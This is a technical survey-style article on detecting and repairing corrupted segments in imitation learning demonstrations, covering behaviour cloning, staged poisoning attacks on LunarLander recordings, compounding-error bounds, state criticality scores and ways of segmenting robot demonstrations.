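# Detecting and repairing corrupted segments in imitation learning demonstrations

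## How part of a demonstration becomes corrupted

Imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of a person or program performing it, such as a person steering a robot arm with a joystick or an existing program playing a game. Each recording is called a demonstration, or trajectory. Engineers use imitation learning when it is easier to collect good examples than to define success, and when learning by trial and error would be unsafe.

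Most methods assume that the demonstrations are correct. Those that allow for bad ones have usually classified whole demonstrations as good or bad, but many are only partly bad. A person teaching a robot may drop an object once and then finish the task correctly, or an intruder may rewrite a few seconds of a recording and leave the rest unchanged. Corruption here means any departure of the recorded data from a correct performance, deliberate or accidental. A segment is a continuous stretch of one demonstration, from a few steps to half its length.

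### States, actions and the behaviour cloning loss

A demonstration is a sequence of pairs, each made up of the state of the world at one time step and the action the demonstrator took in it. In LunarLander, for example, a computer game in which a spacecraft has to settle on a landing pad, the state is eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and the contact of each leg with the ground). The four actions are firing the main, left or right engine and doing nothing. The game also gives rewards. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) tested a defence against altered demonstrations on a version of the game where the reward is 320 points for landing on both legs, −100 for a crash and −0.3 for using the main engine. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. A policy is the learned rule that chooses an action in each state, usually by giving every possible action a probability.

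Rewards serve to judge a policy afterwards. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train one, makes no use of them. It turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the label. In the standard recipe, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out, the programmer first pools the steps of all demonstrations into one list of N state-action pairs. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise an average over that list:

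L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, sᵢ, θ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the policy's output matches the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ. With a finite set of actions, ℓ is −ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ), where π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, ℓ is the squared distance between the recorded action and the policy's action.

The loss gives every pair the weight 1/N whether or not aᵢ was a good action, so reproducing a mistaken action lowers the loss by the same rule as reproducing a correct one. Suppose that ten demonstrations pass through nearly the same state, where the correct action is to fire the main engine. Seven of them fire it, and three, which someone has altered, do nothing. If p is the policy's probability of firing, the loss at that state is proportional to −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. The policy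 therefore learns to make the mistake 30% of the time, the same rate as in the data. Under the squared loss, the policy learns the average action instead. If seven demonstrations steer to +1 and three steer to −1, it learns a command of 0.4, which none of them contains.

Averaging over steps also gives more weight to long recordings. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies on simulated robot demonstrations from two experienced and two inexperienced operators. On a task called Square, placing a square nut on a rod, the inexperienced operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average. They therefore supplied 66% of the training sequences in a training set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each group.

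Mistakes can also grow once the policy is running. A small error takes it into a state that the demonstrations did not cover, where its next action is less reliable and can lead it further off course. Santana describes this as covariate shift with compounding errors. So a short bad segment may reduce return more than its length suggests, depending on where it occurs.

### Attackers, slips and sensors

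An attacker with access to the dataset has reason to alter only a little of it. Many attacks on machine learning change the input at a few strategic places and leave the rest intact, and Dasgupta builds two such attacks on demonstrations. The directed attack starts at the beginning, middle or end of a recording and replaces each action in a consecutive run with the one that would have led farthest from the state the spacecraft reached next. Unlike the directed attack, the gradient-based attack requires knowledge of the reward, as well as access to the learner's policy network. It swaps actions between scattered steps chosen using gradients. The attacker in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) plants a hidden trigger, and can edit the whole dataset but can't see inside the policy that others will train on it. Researchers staged all of these attacks themselves.

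Operators make errors even when researchers don't stage them. On the Square task, Guo and colleagues counted demonstrations in which the operator lost hold of the nut or had to grasp it again, and found 24 and 14 out of 50 for the two inexperienced operators and 6 and 3 out of 50 for the two experienced ones. These demonstrations reach the goal, so a filter that checks only for success would keep them all. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair regrasped the nut in 27% of episodes, compared with 9% for policies trained on the experienced pair's demonstrations. This fits the idea that cloning reproduces the operators' slips, though a weaker policy would also drop the nut more often for other reasons.

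Longer tasks give more room for error. In the user study in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 76% of trials contained an error when people taught a robot a long manipulation task in one go, compared with 54.54% when they taught it stage by stage. Faults tend to belong to a particular stage of the task. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) lists unstable first grasps, grippers opened too early and backtracking while one arm hands an object to the other. People also skip steps. In *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, Hussein and Begum (2022) give the example of someone who shows a robot how to make tea ten times and once or twice forgets to turn off the oven because the phone rang. Such an omission appears in the recording only as a next step that comes too soon, with no clumsy movement to mark it.

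It is not always obvious how much of a slip counts as corruption. If a demonstrator drops a nut and picks it up again, the drop is an error, but the pickup is the correct response, and a policy that drops nuts will need to learn that response. The robot data in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) deliberately include such recoveries. In some of the recordings, a policy acts by itself and a person steps in to correct it.

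Sensor faults corrupt the state in a state-action pair. The action may be right for the true state, but it is recorded with a false one. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) simulates sensor failure by adding random noise to every state of an affected demonstration, with a spread of 5% of each variable's standard deviation. This noise covers the whole demonstration, whereas a camera that cuts out for two seconds would corrupt only a segment.

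### Edited records and re-executed demonstrations

A wrong action can enter a recording in two ways, and much of detection and repair depends on which one occurred. In an edited record, someone changed the action labels afterward. The spacecraft still flew the original path, so all the recorded states are correct, even during the altered stretch. In a re-executed demonstration, the spacecraft actually took the wrong action, which changed the next state and, through it, every later one, so the rest of the recording follows a different path.

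Two papers from one research group at the University of New Hampshire show the difference between edited and re-executed records on the same game, Mountain Car. Both start from expert runs with two possible actions. The preprint, *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021), swapped the two actions wherever the expert had used them but kept the recorded observations, which makes an edited record. The conference version, *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection* (Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, 2021), swapped the action and let the swapped action generate the next state, which makes a re-executed record.

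When actions are edited after a demonstration is recorded, the recorded action does not lead to the recorded next state. Someone with a good model of the environment could in principle detect this mismatch, but a test that looks only at the path through the states would find nothing, because that path is normal. Restoring the correct action labels repairs the record completely. When the demonstration is instead re-executed with the wrong action, the recorded actions and states are consistent, but the path strays from the usual one. Restoring the original label does not repair this demonstration, because the original action would not lead to the recorded next state. The steps after the error, even when they are sensible, also start from an unusual state.

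An operator's slip changes what the robot does, whereas tampering with a stored file changes only the record. A sensor fault can do either. If only the recorder uses a noisy measurement, the robot's motion is unaffected. But if the measurement controls the robot, a fault can send it a bad command, which the arm then carries out. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) lists loss of hand tracking among the errors observed when people controlled a robot by gesture.

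Papers sometimes conflate editing a recorded demonstration with re-executing it. Dasgupta's pseudocode for the directed attack changes only action labels. Yet the same paper explains the rejection of demonstrations altered at the beginning by saying that early changes result in incorrect actions downstream. That would be true if the demonstration were re-executed, but editing the record leaves the later steps unchanged.

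### How much is corrupted

Dasgupta describes the extent of an attack by the fraction of demonstrations that contain altered steps, η, and the fraction of steps altered in each of those demonstrations, γ. The attacker knows these values, but the learner does not.

In a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations of 250 steps each, with η = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, the attacker alters 75 steps in each of 600 demonstrations. That is 45,000 of the 250,000 steps, or 18%. Discarding every affected demonstration removes 150,000 steps, or 60% of the data, including 105,000 steps that the attacker never altered. In general, this approach discards unaltered steps that make up a fraction η(1 − γ) of the dataset, here 42%. With γ = 0.9, this share falls to 6%, because only 10% of the steps in each affected demonstration are unaltered.

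In an edited record, the whole 42% is sound data. In a re-executed demonstration, 42% is an upper limit, because unaltered steps after the error may start from states of doubtful usefulness. If the error comes first, this can affect nearly all the unaltered steps.

The 18% figure is an average over the whole dataset, and the share of wrong labels can be much higher in some states. Suppose all 600 altered recordings have their wrong actions in the same opening stretch, as in a directed attack at the beginning. Then 60% of the labels for states in that stretch are wrong. If the altered labels agree with one another, the policy will favour the wrong action there, by the same arithmetic as in the ten demonstrations above, even though 82% of the dataset is untouched.

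### Judging whole demonstrations

The older practice is to judge each demonstration as a whole, as Hussein and colleagues do in their conference paper. They call a demonstration adversarial if it does not follow the definition of the task, such as a recording of tea-making in which nobody adds the water or the tea bag. They use the term even when the demonstrator is not malicious, and name fatigue and unfamiliarity with robots among the causes.

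R-MaxEnt gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to the number of demonstrations the user is prepared to trust, which is assumed to be known. For any choice of weights, the method looks for a policy that reproduces the weighted demonstrations' average values on a set of features, which are quantities computed from states and actions. Many policies can do this, so it takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. It then searches for the weights that minimize this entropy. A demonstration that conflicts with the others makes the combined behaviour look more random, so the search moves its weight towards 0. In simulated sets of six demonstrations, two of them adversarial, the method gave weight 0 to the adversarial ones and weight 1 to the rest.

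The entropy measures agreement, which is only a proxy for correctness. In the preprint's test on a small grid, Hussein and colleagues mixed two correct demonstrations with three random ones, and the method still gave the random ones weight 0, since random behaviour does not agree even with itself. This result would not carry over to a majority of demonstrations that all make the same mistake, because they would agree with each other.

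The Mountain Car tests flipped the actions throughout each corrupted demonstration, so γ was 1 and rejecting the whole demonstration discarded no good data. Hussein and Begum, by contrast, divide tea-making into seven stages, and their incorrect videos skip only one or two. Their system cuts each video into stages before analysing it but then gives the whole video a single weight, so rejecting a faulty video also discards the five or six stages performed correctly.

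Softer weighting does not solve this. Pandian and Baheri train a classifier to compare each demonstration with a small trusted set, and turn its output into a weight between 0.001 and 2. The weight applies equally to every step of a demonstration, so if three steps in ten are wrong, three in ten remain wrong after weighting. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) ignores the boundaries between demonstrations. It splits the data at random into small batches and trains on the batch with the median loss. Correct steps are no longer grouped with the faulty steps around them, but random batches also scatter the run of consecutive errors that might have revealed a bad segment.

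The first decision is where to divide the recording into segments, since a misplaced boundary puts good and bad steps in the same segment. Each segment then needs a test, which can result in keeping a corrupted segment (a false accept) or throwing out a sound one (a false reject). Segments that pass stay in the training set. Those that fail can be left out, or their recorded states or actions can be changed until they are fit for use. Here, "repair" means only changing the states or actions, whereas Dasgupta uses the word for discarding the rejected segments and training on the rest.

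## How the place and amount of corruption affect the policy

The harm a corrupted segment does depends partly on whether the policy can recover after copying a wrong action from it.

### Compounding error

The standard bound on compounding error comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in a simple form. Suppose that an episode has T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

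J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

A classifier with error rate ε would make about Tε mistakes on T unrelated examples. The second factor of T comes from the covariate shift described earlier, because one mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may also go wrong at every remaining step.

The effect of a mistake on this bound depends on how early it occurs, because a wrong action at step t can spoil at most the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. If episodes last 250 steps and ε = 0.001, the policy makes an average of 0.25 mistakes per episode on the expert's states. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the policy never recovers from one, the extra cost is at most 0.001 × (250 + 249 + ... + 1), or about 31. This limit rises to 0.25 × 250 = 62.5, which equals T²ε, if the mistakes all fall on the first step, and drops to 0.25 if they all fall on the last. The extra cost therefore reaches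 the full T²ε only when mistakes come early and the policy doesn't recover. Ross and Bagnell's worst case has the cost (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which is the cost of a policy that goes wrong at the first step with probability εT and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

The bound also depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, which gives J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

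In this second bound, ε is the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, but behaviour cloning controls the error only on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by running the policy, having the expert label each state it reached with the right action, adding these examples to the dataset and training again. This isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings, where the only examples of how to recover are those that demonstrators happened to record, such as picking up a dropped nut. Discarding everything near a slip would remove these examples too.

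### Later theory

The quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for problems with a finite table of states, even if the learner can query the expert, according to the theory reviewed in *Learning When to Stop* (2026). Many problems are easier. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes later work on discrete actions in which the harm from longer episodes disappears in some settings, provided the policy is trained on the log loss, the −ln π used for actions such as LunarLander's four engine commands.

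For continuous actions, such as the motions of a robot arm, their own result suggests the opposite. They consider systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast by themselves, with an expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. Even there, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. Any policy that imitates well enough makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then grow.

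Simchowitz and colleagues also find that simple cloning can avoid this problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In simulations, policies that generate actions from random noise did better than simple cloning, and committing to several actions at once (action chunking) helped further. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise proves that cloning error can grow as 2^H over H steps, and that predicting actions from past states reduces this growth.

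All of this theory assumes that the demonstrations are correct and that mistakes come from imperfect learning. Corruption adds mistakes that better learning does not remove. The bounds describe how far a mistake can spread once the policy has learned it, but whether the policy learns it depends on the data.

### The LunarLander attacks

Dasgupta measured the effect by training policies on altered recordings of LunarLander. A reinforcement learning program trained on the game for 250,000 steps supplied 1,000 clean demonstrations. Dasgupta altered these with four kinds of attack, which were the directed attack at the beginning, middle or end, and the gradient-based attack. For each attack, Dasgupta used every combination of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for η, the fraction of demonstrations altered, and γ, the fraction of steps altered in each of those demonstrations. This made 36 altered datasets of 1,000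 demonstrations each, and Dasgupta trained a policy on each dataset by behaviour cloning.

The gradient-based attack adapts a technique that fools text classifiers by changing as few characters as possible. It estimates how sensitive the reward is to the learner's observation at each step, then swaps actions between the most and least sensitive steps. Swapping two identical actions changes nothing, so the actual amount of corruption may be lower than the nominal level γ.

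The table gives the median reward of each policy before any defence. The third column is η × γ, the share of all steps in the dataset that the attack targets.

| η | γ | Steps altered | Directed, beginning | Directed, end | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% | 272 | 269 | 274 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 18% | 272 | 273 | 266 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 27% | 275 | 269 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | −228 | 144 | 218 |
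| 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | −540 | −17 | −49 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | −382 | −100 | −96 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% | −478 | 128 | 131 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | −364 | −49 | −185 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | −549 | −528 | −338 |

Dasgupta reports that rewards fell less for attacks in the middle than for attacks at the beginning, but plots the rewards for attacks in the middle without listing them. Policies trained on heavily altered data also went through more episodes in the 10,000 evaluation steps, because they failed soon after each start.

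### Number of demonstrations and length of segment

With three demonstrations in ten altered, the policies still land, even when 90% of each altered recording is wrong. With six in ten altered, they mostly fail. Dasgupta concludes that the share of demonstrations altered (η) has a greater effect than the share of steps altered in each one (γ). The table allows a cleaner test of this than the paper makes. Altering 90% of the steps in 30% of the demonstrations produces as many wrong labels as altering 30% of the steps in 90% of them, 27% of the dataset in both cases. For attacks at the beginning, the reward is 275 when 30% of the demonstrations are altered and −478 when 90% are.

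A likely reason is that the policy, by Dasgupta's definition, always takes the most probable action, which is the one that appears most often in the demonstrations. In the earlier example, with three wrong demonstrations in ten, the cloned policy erred 30% of the time because it drew its actions at random from the learned probabilities. Always taking the most probable action would have avoided these errors. At η = 0.3, the correct action is the most common one throughout the altered stretch, however long that stretch is. At η = 0.6, a wrong action can be more common than the correct one if the altered recordings contain the same wrong action.

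If this is right, the rewards should collapse somewhere around η = 0.5, but Dasgupta tested no value between 0.3 and 0.6. The results for the gradient-based attack fit this explanation only partly. Scattered errors are less likely to outnumber the correct labels in any one kind of state, which would explain the mild losses at γ = 0.3. But the reward is already −49 when the attack targets 36% of all steps, so a simple majority of wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

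Once most demonstrations are wrong, γ matters at least as much as η in some of the results. For attacks at the end, raising η from 0.6 to 0.9 with γ at 0.3 lowers the score by 16 points, while raising γ from 0.3 to 0.6 with η at 0.6 lowers it by 161. Dasgupta's ranking of the two is based mainly on the jump between η = 0.3 and η = 0.6.

Theoretical work often describes corruption with a single number. For example, *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* states its guarantee for a constant fraction of arbitrarily altered state-action pairs, so the guarantee must hold however the bad pairs are arranged. For ordinary behavior cloning, the fraction alone is a poor predictor of how well the policy will perform, since 27% corruption was harmless in one arrangement and ruinous in another.

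The rewards also don't fall steadily as γ rises. For attacks at the beginning with η = 0.6, they go from −228 to −540 and back up to −382, and with η = 0.9 the highest of the three rewards is at γ = 0.6. Little can be concluded from this, because Dasgupta gives a single median for each setting, with no spread across training runs. The paper also lists the gradient-based results a second time, for a test that divides demonstrations into three parts instead of two. The reward before defence at η = 0.6 and γ = 0.3 is 218 in the first list and −45 in the second. If the undefended policies were trained the same way both times, two runs of one setting can differ by 263 points, which is more than the rebound from −540 to −382.

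Scores this low are all failures. The game deducts 100 points for a crash, and to reach −540 through fuel use alone, the lander would also have to fire its main engine almost 1,500 times. The standard version also deducts points for moving away from the pad, so a very low score probably means the lander flew wildly before it crashed. Only the large differences, between policies that land and policies that don't, are worth trusting.

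### Is an early error worse?

Attacks at the beginning of a demonstration lower the reward much more than attacks at the end. At η = 0.6, the rewards are −228, −540 and −382 for attacks at the beginning, and 144, −17 and −100 for attacks at the end. Dasgupta attributes this to early mistakes taking the spacecraft further off course and leaving it less able to recover, which matches the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's bound. This explanation holds even if the attack edits only the labels. The later part of each recording then still shows a good landing, but a policy that has learned the wrong opening actions never reaches those states, so it doesn't benefit from the correct labels there.

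The gap nearly disappears at the heaviest setting (−549 against −528). Dasgupta does not explain how an attack that starts at the end of a recording can alter the following 90% of its steps. Presumably the altered stretch extends back towards the start. If so, the two attacks share at least 80% of the steps, and "early" and "late" are poor descriptions of them.

A more basic difficulty is that timing and state are linked in LunarLander. Every episode starts with the spacecraft high up with a random velocity and ends with it near the ground, so the experiment can't separate the effect of making a mistake early from the effect of making it in that kind of state. These effects are easier to separate in robot manipulation, because a delicate moment can come at any point in the task. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), for example, the gripper opened during the lift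 in 64 of 80 demonstrations, and the cloned policy succeeded in 3.3% of attempts.

### Critical states

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, score each state by how much a small action error there raises the chance of failure. They call the score SCRIM, for State Criticality Measure. If a* is the expert's action in state s, and b is the largest disturbance allowed, the criticality of the state is

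C(s) = max over |δ| ≤ b of Q(s, a* + δ) − Q(s, a*)

Q predicts the episode's score, which is −1 for success and 0 for failure, so a higher Q means a worse expected outcome. Suppose the robot would succeed 90% of the time after the expert's action and 30% of the time after the worst small disturbance. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, Q rises from −0.9 to −0.3, so the criticality is 0.6. In a forgiving state, no small disturbance changes the outcome much, so the criticality is near 0.

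Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a robot task, so Ciftci and colleagues learn it. They first clone a policy from the demonstrations and freeze it. A second network, the adversary, takes the state as input and adds a small disturbance to the frozen policy's action before the robot carries it out. Over many episodes, a third network, the critic, learns to predict the outcome, and the adversary learns to choose disturbances that the critic predicts will cause failure. The researchers then compare the critic's value for each recorded action in the demonstrations with its value after the adversary disturbs that action. Because the adversary stays active throughout training, the critic's predictions include further disturbances later in the episode, so the score only approximates the effect of a single error.

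The tests covered four simulated tasks (stacking cubes, turning a faucet, inserting a peg and hammering a nail) and two with a real arm (stacking cubes and hanging a roll of tape on a hook). The scores peak at moments of alignment. In hammering, they peak as the gripper lines up over the hammer's handle, just before contact. In cube stacking, they peak before the grasp and again late in the episode, before the cube is set down. Errors of similar size during the initial reach are often recoverable.

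This means that earlier mistakes are not always worse. The time left in an episode limits how much harm a mistake can do, but a mistake with a hundred steps to go may do no harm if the arm can correct its course. Ciftci and colleagues derive a bound in which criticality, C(s), replaces the number of remaining steps used in the worst-case calculation. Under some smoothness conditions, the gap between expert and learner is at most a constant times the average of the product of C(s) and the squared action error at s, plus smaller terms.

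They also tested whether the scores identify steps where errors cause failures. When the adversary disturbed only the highest-scoring steps (between 5% and 30% of them, depending on the task), success fell by 13 points on three tasks and 20 on the hammering task. Disturbing the same share of steps at random lowered it by 1 to 6 points. Random noise at the high-scoring steps lowered success by at most 3 points. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its place, which suggests that a deliberate attack may do far more damage in a critical segment than a noisy sensor would.

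The score's usefulness depends on the quality of the critic. When Ciftci and colleagues repeated the test with networks saved halfway through training, the advantage over random steps disappeared on three of the four tasks.

### Training on the critical states

If errors at critical states cause most failures, a policy should gain from learning those states more accurately. Ciftci and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first gives each step a weight in the behaviour cloning loss that rises exponentially with its score. The second keeps only 25% of the recorded states, favouring those with high scores, and weights them equally in training. The table shows the success rate over 100 attempts at each simulated task and 25 at each robot task.

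| Task | All data, equal weights | All data, weighted by score | Random 25% | 25% chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube stacking, simulated | 68 | 91 | 73 | 83 |
| Faucet | 39 | 47 | 41 | 43 |
| Peg insertion | 26 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Hammering | 61 | 83 | 60 | 77 |
| Cube stacking, robot | 56 | 76 | 52 | 68 |
| Tape hanging, robot | 56 | 88 | 48 | 60 |

Weighting raised average success in simulation from 48.5% to 61.5%. The strongest alternative score, based on how much the predicted outcome varies across arbitrary actions, reached 49.2%. Weighting by closeness to the object reduced average success to 2%.

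The gains on simulated cube stacking, hammering and tape hanging are too large to be due to chance. The 8-point gain on the faucet task could be due to chance, and the 20-point gain on robot cube stacking amounts to five more successes in 25 attempts. Peg insertion didn't improve. Ciftci and colleagues think this is because the policy was already accurate at the critical states, so giving them extra weight had little to correct. In cube stacking, the equally weighted policy made its larger errors at the critical states, and weighting reduced those errors.

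Selection by score averaged 54% success in simulation, compared with 48.5% for the full dataset. Some states evidently matter much more than others for training, but the rest can still matter, since peg insertion succeeded only about half as often with either quarter of the data.

### How far a disturbed action spreads

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, took a different approach and measured the path of the robot after an error, across twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At a given state Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and recorded the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed paths. If that distance is d after j steps, the growth rate λ is the slope in

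ln d ≈ α + λj

where α reflects the size of the original disturbance. A positive λ means that the error grows. For lifting a cube the median was 0.015 per step, which multiplies an error by about 1.4 over 24 steps. For hanging a tool, which requires a precise insertion, it was 0.026, or a factor of about 1.9.

States in the same task varied widely around the median. On four tasks with human demonstrations, errors clearly doubled or more within 24 steps at 15% to 31% of the demonstrated states, and clearly halved at fewer than 3%. At the rest, the change was smaller or too uncertain to classify. Most of the growth came in the first few steps and then tended to level off, so it was much milder than exponential growth over a whole episode.

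Letting the policy choose a new action at every step rarely led to a clear drop in the error. This is compatible with Ciftci and colleagues' view that errors during a reach are often recoverable, because a lasting deviation need not become a failure. An arm can stay a centimetre to one side of its original path and still grasp the cube. Whether the deviation causes a failure depends on how much precision the next stage requires, so the state is again a better guide than the time step to an error's effect.

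### From disturbed actions to corrupted recordings

Both robot studies disturb actions while a robot or policy is running, not the demonstrations from which a policy learns, so applying their results to corrupted training data is an inference. It is reasonable because a policy that learns a wrong action at a critical state will tend to repeat it whenever it reaches that state. But on simulated cube stacking, the adversary could change each part of an action by at most 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas a corrupted label can be the opposite of the right action. An error that large may do harm even in states where a tiny one does not. Correct demonstrations of the same moment may also outweigh the bad one, as seems to have happened in LunarLander at η = 0.3. A direct test would put the same corruption into critical segments and error-tolerant ones, at matched times in the episode, and compare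 the policies trained on each.

Criticality scores can be misleading on suspect data because they compare the recorded action, which is assumed to be correct, with a disturbed version of it. If an attacker has already replaced the recorded action with one that leads to failure, Q is high before the disturbance and can barely rise further. The difference is then close to 0, so a corrupted step at a critical moment appears to tolerate errors. If the corruption is subtle enough to leave the score high, weighting by criticality multiplies the influence of the wrong label. Computing scores on trusted demonstrations and applying them to similar moments in the suspect ones would avoid the first problem, but a separate test would still be needed to check whether each recorded action is right.

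## Dividing demonstrations into segments

A corruption test classifies each segment of a recording as a whole, so the choice of segments limits how much sound data can be kept, even if the test is perfect. Some researchers cut recordings at fixed fractions of their length, while others cut at events such as the gripper opening or at changes in the camera image. A method can also score every step without cutting the recording, using either the step alone or a window around it.

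### Equal parts by time

Dasgupta splits each demonstration into two or three parts of equal length. This method needs only the number of steps, so it works on any recording, including those from games with no gripper. But the cuts can fall anywhere relative to the corruption.

Suppose a demonstration has 300 steps and the 41 actions from step 130 to step 170 are wrong, leaving 259 correct ones. The table shows how many steps remain for training if a perfect test rejects every segment that contains a wrong action.

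| Equal parts | Steps in each | Steps left, edited record | Steps left, re-executed and never back on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 5 | 60 | 240 | 120 |
| 10 | 30 | 240 | 120 |
| 300 | 1 | 259 | 129 |

If the demonstration is split into two parts, the cut at step 150 runs through the corrupted stretch, so both halves contain corrupted steps. With three parts, only the middle one does. With ten, the test rejects steps 121–150 and 151–180. More parts don't always help. Four do worse than three because one cut again falls at step 150, and five do as well as ten because the whole corrupted stretch fits inside one part.

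The last column shows the worst case for a re-executed demonstration, in which the robot never gets back on course after step 170 and only the parts that end before step 130 are sound. Most real cases should fall between the two columns. If the robot is back on its usual path after step 230, dividing the demonstration into ten parts leaves 180 sound steps, and dividing it into three leaves 100. When Dasgupta attacked the middle of recordings, the classifier accepted the parts before the attack and rejected those after it, as in the last column.

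Equal division also makes it hard to compare one demonstration with another. *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same fraction of the running time can show different stages of the task, because operators pause, fail grasps and work in different ways. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one operator pauses for 50 steps after step 20. The halfway point of that recording is step 75, when the task is only a quarter done. A test that compares its first half with the first half of a normal recording would compare a quarter of the task with half of it. *SARM* (2025) makes the same objection for folding T-shirts, and instead trains a model on stages that people have marked by hand.

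### Events in the robot's motion

*Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations in Robotic Manipulation* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced S2I, which cuts demonstrations at keyframes, the moments when the gripper changes state or the robot's velocity approaches zero. Finding these keyframes requires only the robot's record of its gripper and motion, with no images or training. In pick-and-place tasks, the cuts tend to match the stages because the gripper changes state when it picks up or puts down an object.

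Gripper signals can flicker, so later versions filter them. *NS-VLA* (2026) counts a change only if it lasts three frames, pairs each closing of the gripper with the next opening, and ignores grasps too short to have carried anything. It then matches the remaining grasps one to one with the steps of a written plan. *CycleVLA* (2026) combines the results from three gripper thresholds and removes isolated idle stretches. When people checked its subtasks on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, they found an average error of 5.7 steps, or 3.8%. That error matters little in a 100-step segment, but it can put several corrupted steps on the wrong side of a boundary.

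Faulty demonstrations are harder to divide this way. The NS-VLA procedure leaves a recording whole if its grasps don't match the plan. Someone who carries an object halfway, drops it and picks it up again has made two grasps where the plan has one, so the procedure may fail to divide the recordings that most need it. It also reads the gripper commands from the recorded actions, which an attacker may have edited. The measured gripper position would be more reliable if the attacker changed only the actions.

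Stops mark segment boundaries less reliably than gripper changes do. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) notes that a pause need not mark a change of task. An operator who hesitates therefore creates extra segments. The paper also notes that speed is a poor guide when the robot is pressing or sliding against something, because the movements are short and noise makes up more of the signal. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) reviews ways of removing false boundaries, including statistical tests for real change points. Its own method looks for a single segmentation that fits all the demonstrations.

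Task-specific scripts fix the number of segments in advance. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding bad subtasks without trusted examples. It uses configuration files to cut simulated demonstrations and, for a real robot, a script that detects cues such as the gripper opening or the hand rising above a set height. One of its tasks has three stages: picking up a piece of broccoli, placing it in a drawer and closing the drawer.

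Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a person retries a failed step or returns to an earlier one. If the script ends the placing stage when the gripper first opens, for example, dropping the broccoli ends that stage early. The second attempt then counts as closing the drawer, so even a good attempt would look wrong when a test compared it with other people's drawer-closing. Some of their participants also recorded only some of the subtasks, which a fixed number of segments can't represent either.

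### Changes in the camera image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Visual Decomposer*, find boundaries from video alone. An image encoder, already trained on other data, turns each frame o into a list of numbers φ(o). The distance between two frames is

d(o, o′) = ‖φ(o) − φ(o′)‖

The method takes the last frame as the first goal and works backwards. Within a stage, each frame should be farther from the goal than the frame after it. When a frame is closer instead, the method places a boundary there, makes that frame the new goal and repeats the process. If the distances going backwards are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 5, the boundary falls at the frame with distance 5.

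The method needs almost no extra computing and no knowledge of the task, but the distances are noisy, so Zhang, Li and colleagues smooth them and set a minimum time between boundaries. The method also depends on steady visual progress within each stage, which a fumbling operator doesn't make. Briefly moving away from the goal can look like the start of a new stage. Their simulated kitchen tests used only successful demonstrations.

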